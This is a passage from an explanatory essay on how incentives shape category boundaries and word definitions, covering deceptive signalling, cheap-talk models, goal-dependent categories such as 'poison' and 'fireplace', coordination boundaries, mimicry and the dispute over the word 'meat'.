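If the buyer fully accounts for the new definition, the seller seems to gain nothing from the word "gold". The buyer will pay for a two-in-three chance of gold, and would pay the same if the seller wrote "class A" on the invoice instead. A seller who insists on "gold" probably expects some buyers to forget the announcement, or to pass the invoice on to people who never heard it.

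Davis makes this argument with the word "funny". Suppose you are sad that you aren't funny, so you redefine the word to cover your jokes. You know about the new definition, because you wrote it. It can still cheer you up, but only if you keep associating the word with its old meaning, since nobody wants to be funny for the sake of the word itself. This is wireheading, with you as both the sender and the receiver.

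The drawback is that you will probably stop improving. You could practise in front of a mirror or study the timing of great comedians, but you are less likely to do either if you have damaged the concept you need to recognise that your jokes need work. Davis declines to say whether the redefinition is rational if it makes you happy. Davis also allows that giving an old word a new sense can be useful and honest if the speaker makes clear which sense they mean.

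The same idea offers a solution to the firefly problem. Davis takes it from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who look for a signal's meaning in situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. Mates both gain from finding each other, so the flash means "mate here", and the predator's use of it is false even after the prey has learned to expect it. Davis compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without material around it. On this account, the gold seller exploits a meaning that other buyers and sellers maintain. If the two parties had agreed on the odd definition for a shared purpose, it would be their meaning of the word.

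People can exploit a shared meaning only so far. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) models deceptive signalling and tests the model with data from an online experiment. In the model, deception depends mainly on the receiver's trust, and attempts to deceive easily damage that trust. A sender can build trust by consistently telling the truth and then exploit it, much as the engineer's "blegg" is useful to the supplier because it is usually accurate.

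### Categories between people who disagree

Senders can also shape categories in their own interest when the receiver understands perfectly well what is going on. Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'* (2021), discusses a game of this kind, taken from Skyrms, in response to a paper by the philosopher Manolo Martínez. It has three states, which we can take to be equally likely, and the receiver chooses one of three actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's:

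| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

When a sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, the receiver can either guess which state it is, for an average payoff of 5, or take action 3 for a certain 8. The receiver takes action 3, and the sender gets 10 instead of 2. The receiver knows what the signal covers and would have preferred a separate signal for each state, but still averages 8.67 per round, compared with 6.67 if the sender said nothing.

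Martínez argues against singling out one signal as deceptive when it belongs to a code that both parties help maintain. Davis accepts that "lying" may be the wrong word here, but still distinguishes a map made to describe the world from one made to control someone else's decisions.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard economic model of such conflicts. It models cheap talk, which means messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't check. In a common textbook version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, and the sender always wants the action to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the action's distance from their own ideal.

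The sender and receiver can't sustain an even split into "low" and "high". The receiver would respond to those messages with 0.25 and 0.75, the midpoints of the two halves. A sender who sees 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so they say "high". Any sender who sees a value above 0.4 would do the same. A receiver who realises this changes the two responses to 0.2 and 0.7, which moves the sender's switching point to 0.35, and so on.

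The process settles at 0.3, where the responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between them, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Three categories are impossible with this bias because each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, and three such intervals would total more than 1 in length.

The conflict makes the receiver's estimates less accurate. Expected squared error is 0.083 with no message, 0.021 with an even split and 0.031 with the split at 0.3. Crawford and Sobel show under further assumptions that, if the two parties use the most informative code available, the receiver does better as their preferences become more alike. In this version, halving the bias to 0.05 allows three categories, and a bias of 0.25 or more rules out any useful message.

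Conflicting interests thus make the categories coarse and uneven, but each is still an unbroken interval. If a sender prefers the "high" message at one value, they also prefer it at every greater value, so "low" can't include a separate range of higher values. The receiver isn't fooled, because they know the sender's bias and interpret each message accordingly. The engineer's odd boundary comes from a payment attached to the label itself and a factory that still takes "blegg" in its old sense, neither of which is in this model.

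## Predators, poisons, fireplaces and meat: boundaries that depend on goals

The engineer and the gold seller distort a category because they benefit when someone else guesses wrong. Demski objected that a boundary that predicts badly can be the best one to use even when there is nobody to fool. He raised this with Davis in private emails in November 2019, which are known only from Davis's account in a memoir he published in 2023.

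Demski gave the example of a prey animal that hears a rustle in the bushes. The cause is usually not a predator, but the animal is better off jumping away every time. He argued that the best way to classify things always depends on costs and benefits, and that appeals to consequences go wrong only when they are shortsighted or made in bad faith.

Suppose the animal loses 1 unit by fleeing and 100 by being caught, fleeing always works, and staying near a predator is always fatal. If the chance of a predator is *p*, the animal loses 100*p* on average by staying, so it should flee whenever *p* is above 1%. Now suppose a population hears 100 rustles, and predators cause three of them. The population loses 100 units if the animals always flee and 300 if they never do. If they can't tell the rustles apart, the best rule is to flee from all of them, even though 97 of the 100 alarms are false.

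Davis first replied that this was a limitation of evolution as a designer. A cleanly designed mind would estimate the probability of a predator separately from how bad it would be to meet one, and combine the two only when it had to act. It could use its values to choose which variables to pay attention to, but its beliefs about those variables would come from the data.

Keeping the two apart has an advantage. If the animal is starving and there is food by the bush, it might lose 5 units by running away, which raises the threshold to 5%. An animal that knows the chance of a predator is 3% will now stay and eat. One that has only learned to sort rustles into "dangerous" and "safe" at the old threshold will keep running. But the first animal has to store a probability for every kind of sound, while the second stores only a yes or a no, so the cruder design could easily be better if the losses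 rarely change.

The example also exposes a gap in how the factory scores categories. Squared error treats a missed predator and a false alarm as equally bad, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. For the prey animal, missing a predator is far worse. Squared error can reward the animal for believing that the chance of a predator is 3%, but deciding whether to run at that chance also requires weighing how bad each mistake would be.

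Demski's second argument was that a mind reasons with probabilities because doing so helps it get what it wants, so even the rules of accurate belief are justified by their consequences. If a mind has one module that pursues its goals and another that pursues accuracy, it is two agents, and it is hard to see why the first would approve of a design that includes the second. Demski agreed that letting goals influence beliefs creates a serious risk of wireheading, but he thought that forbidding it altogether led to conclusions that were just as strange.

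Davis had no immediate answer, but wrote back in January 2021 and conceded that a shortcut evolution found can be good engineering, although there are laws about which shortcuts work. Davis also agreed that it would be odd if an AI system had to reason differently about rewriting its own code than about rewriting any other program. Davis now regarded accurate belief, like power or money, as a means to almost any end, but still felt that it was more fundamental and couldn't say why. One idea was that the theorems about why many different goals favour seeking power might extend to seeking accuracy. If they didn't, the reason might explain why accuracy seemed more fundamental.

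### Why accuracy might be special

Demski's post *The Credit Assignment Problem*, about how learners turn feedback into better behaviour, suggests a partial answer. It contrasts learning to predict with learning to act. Someone who predicts rain and sees sunshine knows which prediction was wrong and in which direction to change it. Actions don't come with corrections like this. An animal that flees may never find out what would have happened if it had stayed, and one that is hungry on Friday can't tell which of the week's decisions to blame.

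Demski conjectures that a learner therefore has to split the task, learning from experience to predict how well things will go and then using those predictions to judge its actions. If that is right, accuracy differs from money and power because a mind needs some of it to learn how to pursue anything else. Demski calls this part of the post intuitive and conjectural. He also discusses a possible exception, policy gradient methods, which credit each reward to all the actions that came before it and rely on the mistakes cancelling out. As he understands them, these methods learn from much noisier signals and need similar situations to keep recurring.

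The conjecture gives a learner a reason to accurately predict the results of its own actions, but not to be accurate about everything, so goals still determine which predictions are worth making.

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski applies a similar idea to meaning, proposing that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the family of philosophical theories to which this belongs. They derive what a representation is about from the function of whatever makes or uses it. Supporters generally take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A map and a place carry the same information about each other, but in Demski's version the map is about the place, and not the other way round, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the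 place.

On this account, the prey animal's alarm need not be a mistake. If evolution tuned it to go off whenever the danger is worth running from, then it means that the danger is worth running from, and the 97 alarms are false only as reports of a predator. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for leopards, which they escape by climbing, and another for eagles, which they escape by hiding under bushes. Whether the first call is translated as "leopard" or "climb", it is useful only if the monkeys give it when a leopard is likely to be there.

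Demski describes lying as choosing words to make the audience believe something the speaker doesn't. He also thinks that someone who cares only about consequences can still try to be accurate, because accuracy is useful in many situations. The prey animal and the gold seller both choose a boundary for its consequences, but only the seller needs someone else to be mistaken.

### Values choose the features

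In the factory, goals affected the category boundaries only through the choice of which features to use and how to measure error, and the data determined the rest. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis distinguishes this from "defining words any way you want".

Choosing the features can be as simple as leaving one out, as most people do with the colour of a toothbrush handle, but the features that matter can also be complicated. Davis's example is "poison", a category that includes cyanide and hemlock. Someone who studied chemicals but had never seen a human would have no reason to group these together. The boundary of "poison" would look contorted on a chart of chemical properties, but it is compact on a chart of what substances do to human health. The boundary would be different for dogs, because the theobromine in chocolate is safe for people in normal amounts but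 can kill a dog.

A boundary is therefore contorted only relative to a set of features. A chemist who accused doctors of gerrymandering the word "poison" would be judging the category by the wrong features. The doctors could say which features they meant and let anyone check the predictions. But once they had chosen human health as their subject, they couldn't leave out cyanide because a friend manufactures it.

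Davis also compares human smiles with tiny smiley faces made of molecules. An image classifier that detects curves might correctly group them by shape, but they share almost nothing that people value about a smile. Somebody trying to teach human values to an AI system therefore can't assume that it will group things as people do, even if it finds real clusters in its data. The system also has to use the features that matter to people, and Davis points out that a mind with different values would have no reason to single those out. Similarly, a non-human mind would have no motive to work out what makes people laugh, and so learn the category "funny". One can't expect such categories to be natural abstractions, even if "tree" is one.

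### The neural fireplace

A commenter on the essay proposed a case in which people stretch a word for convenience and nobody is deceived. Somebody invents a "neural fireplace", a device that gives everyone in the house a realistic hallucination of a fire. Most people find it about as good as an electric or fuel-burning one. They tell their architects to include a fireplace, and the architects understand that they may install whichever of the three keeps the overall cost down.

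The shared word saves effort. If the three kinds are equally common, specifying one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which a client who doesn't care which they get doesn't need. No one can now tell from the word whether the room will be warm, but these clients weren't relying on it for that.

Davis agreed that electric, fuel-burning and neural fireplaces are similar if one cares only about the experience. If one also cares about light and temperature, the first two form a cluster that excludes the neural one. Davis said people should argue for the wider category on those merits, rather than adopt it because the head of Neural Fireplaces, Inc. is a friend who would otherwise be sad.

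The commenter asked what the difference was. "Things our friend wants people to treat as interchangeable" is a feature too, and it is relevant to people's decisions if they care about their friend. The two arguments for the wider category also harm prediction equally, because either way a listener can no longer infer from the word "fireplace" that the object gives heat, and some people will make mistakes until everyone has learned the new usage.

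Davis answered that the friend presumably wants to run a company that makes things people want, and renaming the product doesn't achieve that. Davis conceded that what the friend thinks is also a fact about the world, so one could sort objects by it. But a category defined by that fact alone predicts almost nothing else, much like the title "Vice President" in Bob's factory. It is hard to see why anyone would want to belong to such a category unless somebody is exploiting the word's old meaning.

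The commenter replied that this depends on the friend, who might be happy for people to buy the device out of sympathy. If the buyers are happy to do so and know exactly what it is, changing the word gets him something he wants without giving anyone a false belief. The commenter suggested that the original argument about gender categories might depend on a similar question, whether people want others to use a word for them out of care or only on the merits, but said that answering it would take knowledge the commenter didn't have.

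This reply shows that Davis's two explanations, deception and wireheading, don't cover a courtesy that everyone understands as a courtesy. The exception is narrow, though, because words spread beyond the people who know the arrangement. One could test the friend's case by telling every customer at the till that the device gives off no heat. If sales stay the same, people were buying it out of sympathy or for the hallucination. If sales fall, some of them had been relying on the old meaning.

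A shared word can also mislead people about the speaker. Another commenter noted that real fireplaces already raise this problem, since some heat a room and others are mostly decorative. In the commenter's example, people in the countryside value a second source of heat because their electricity takes longer to come back after a storm. A city politician who scoffs that a decorative model is "not a real fireplace" may be pretending to share their priorities. Everyone knows what the fireplace does, but listeners may form a false belief about the politician.

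### Agreeing on a line

Davis's memoir lists coordination as a third reason for drawing an unnatural boundary. The other two are wireheading and what Davis calls "war", which means damaging someone else's picture of the world to make them do what you want. The age of majority is a boundary drawn for coordination. It gives up some accuracy in exchange for agreement, and a small calculation shows when the trade is worth making.

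Suppose a shopkeeper and a police officer each judge whether a teenager is mature enough to buy alcohol. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, and both are wrong in 1%. A rule based on date of birth is wrong in 20% of cases, but they never disagree about what it requires. If a shared error does 1 unit of harm and a disagreement does *c* units, using their own judgement does 0.01 + 0.18*c* units of harm on average, and using the rule does 0.20. When *c* is above about 1.06, the pair should therefore use the date-of-birth boundary, even though it predicts maturity less well.

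People can also resist a new boundary without meaning to mislead anyone. *Teleosemantics!* describes the speakers of a language as maintaining a shared map, partly by correcting each other's usage. Demski thinks this explains pedantry, which seems pointless when everyone has understood the sentence but helps keep the language coherent.

But once many people rely on the same word, anyone who can move its boundary can influence them all. Davis acknowledges in the memoir that the same proposal can count as both coordination, because it gives everyone a common definition, and war, because the people who preferred another definition lose.

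### Mimics

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* first considers things that resemble members of a category in some features but not others. Davis calls such a thing a mimic if some process has shaped it to match an original in many of its traits but not all. For example, some toxic butterflies have distinctive wing markings that warn predators off, and other species have evolved similar markings without making the toxin. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. The two kinds of butterfly form one compact cluster when compared only by their wings, but two clusters when toxicity is included.

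Changes over time can show which species is the mimic, even though resemblance alone can't. If the toxic butterfly's markings changed, natural selection would push the harmless one to follow. Selection wouldn't push the toxic butterfly to follow a change in the harmless one, because the difference would make the toxic one's warning more reliable. This gives an observer evidence about what the markings are for without guessing at anybody's intentions.

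Not all mimics deceive. In another of Davis's examples, two people are feeding ducks in a park where an inventor is testing lifelike robot ducks. Anyone close enough to hear the gears can tell them apart, but someone who only wants to watch them can call them all ducks without making a mistake that matters. The difference can also be obvious. In a water fight, everyone understands "don't point that gun at me", although squirt guns are usually brightly coloured so that nobody will take them for real ones.

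Davis calls this kind of harmless mimicry fragile. The robots in the park don't digest the bread, but store it in a compartment that somebody empties later. A visitor who had come to nourish the birds would therefore be wrong about what mattered for that goal.

### The fight over "meat"

Davis's real-world example is the word "meat". People who oppose factory farming may hope to replace meat with substitutes that match its taste, texture and nutrition. If a manufactured steak were physically identical to one from a cow, Davis thinks a shopper used to supermarkets would have no reason to reject it, though a society that attached ritual importance to hunting might have one. Actual substitutes are less convincing, and a customer who orders "a burger" and gets a veggie burger will probably notice and complain.

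As meat substitutes improve, animal advocates and farmers have more reason to fight over the word "meat". Advocates have a moral incentive to count even bad substitutes as meat, and farmers have a financial incentive to exclude even excellent ones. People have also fought over a food's colour, which can signal what the food is. In the late nineteenth century, American dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring margarine to be dyed pink so that nobody would confuse it with butter.

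Each side would gain from its own definition, so a motive can't show which definition is distorted. A good substitute may belong with beef if taste matters most, but may not if texture does, and Davis says that the mathematics of clusters can't determine which matters more. If origin matters, "flesh from an animal" is a compact category however much money farmers make from it. Vegetarians find that category as useful as cattle farmers do, because they want to know whether they are eating an animal.

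Davis also explains how a new definition could change what people eat. If "burger" came to include the plant-based kind, customers who insisted on beef would have to use more words to order it, and those who didn't mind, or were too shy to complain, would take what the restaurant gave them. If 30 out of 100 customers insisted on beef, changing the default could switch the other 70 meals from beef to plants. If the menu says clearly what a burger now is, this works through people's reluctance to make a fuss, and nobody needs to believe anything false. An advocate might therefore push for the wider definition without hoping to deceive anyone.

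The name "veggie burger" is easier to judge than "burger" alone, because "veggie" indicates that the burger contains no meat. Someone who wants to ban the name as misleading has to show that buyers expect meat, or something else the product lacks, such as the nutrition of a meat burger. If buyers know what they are getting, supporters of the ban need a different justification, and the financial motive becomes a more plausible explanation for the ban.

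Some advocates may want the wider definition of "meat" regardless of what the substitutes are like, because it would spare animals a life of torture. Davis can't prove them wrong and accepts that the stakes are high. Davis makes the same concession about telling the public that masks don't work so that medical staff can have them. In both cases, the statement may do good, but it doesn't make the listener's predictions more accurate. A diner who hears "meat" used this way may have helped an animal, but can no longer tell from the word whether the dish will taste or feel like meat.
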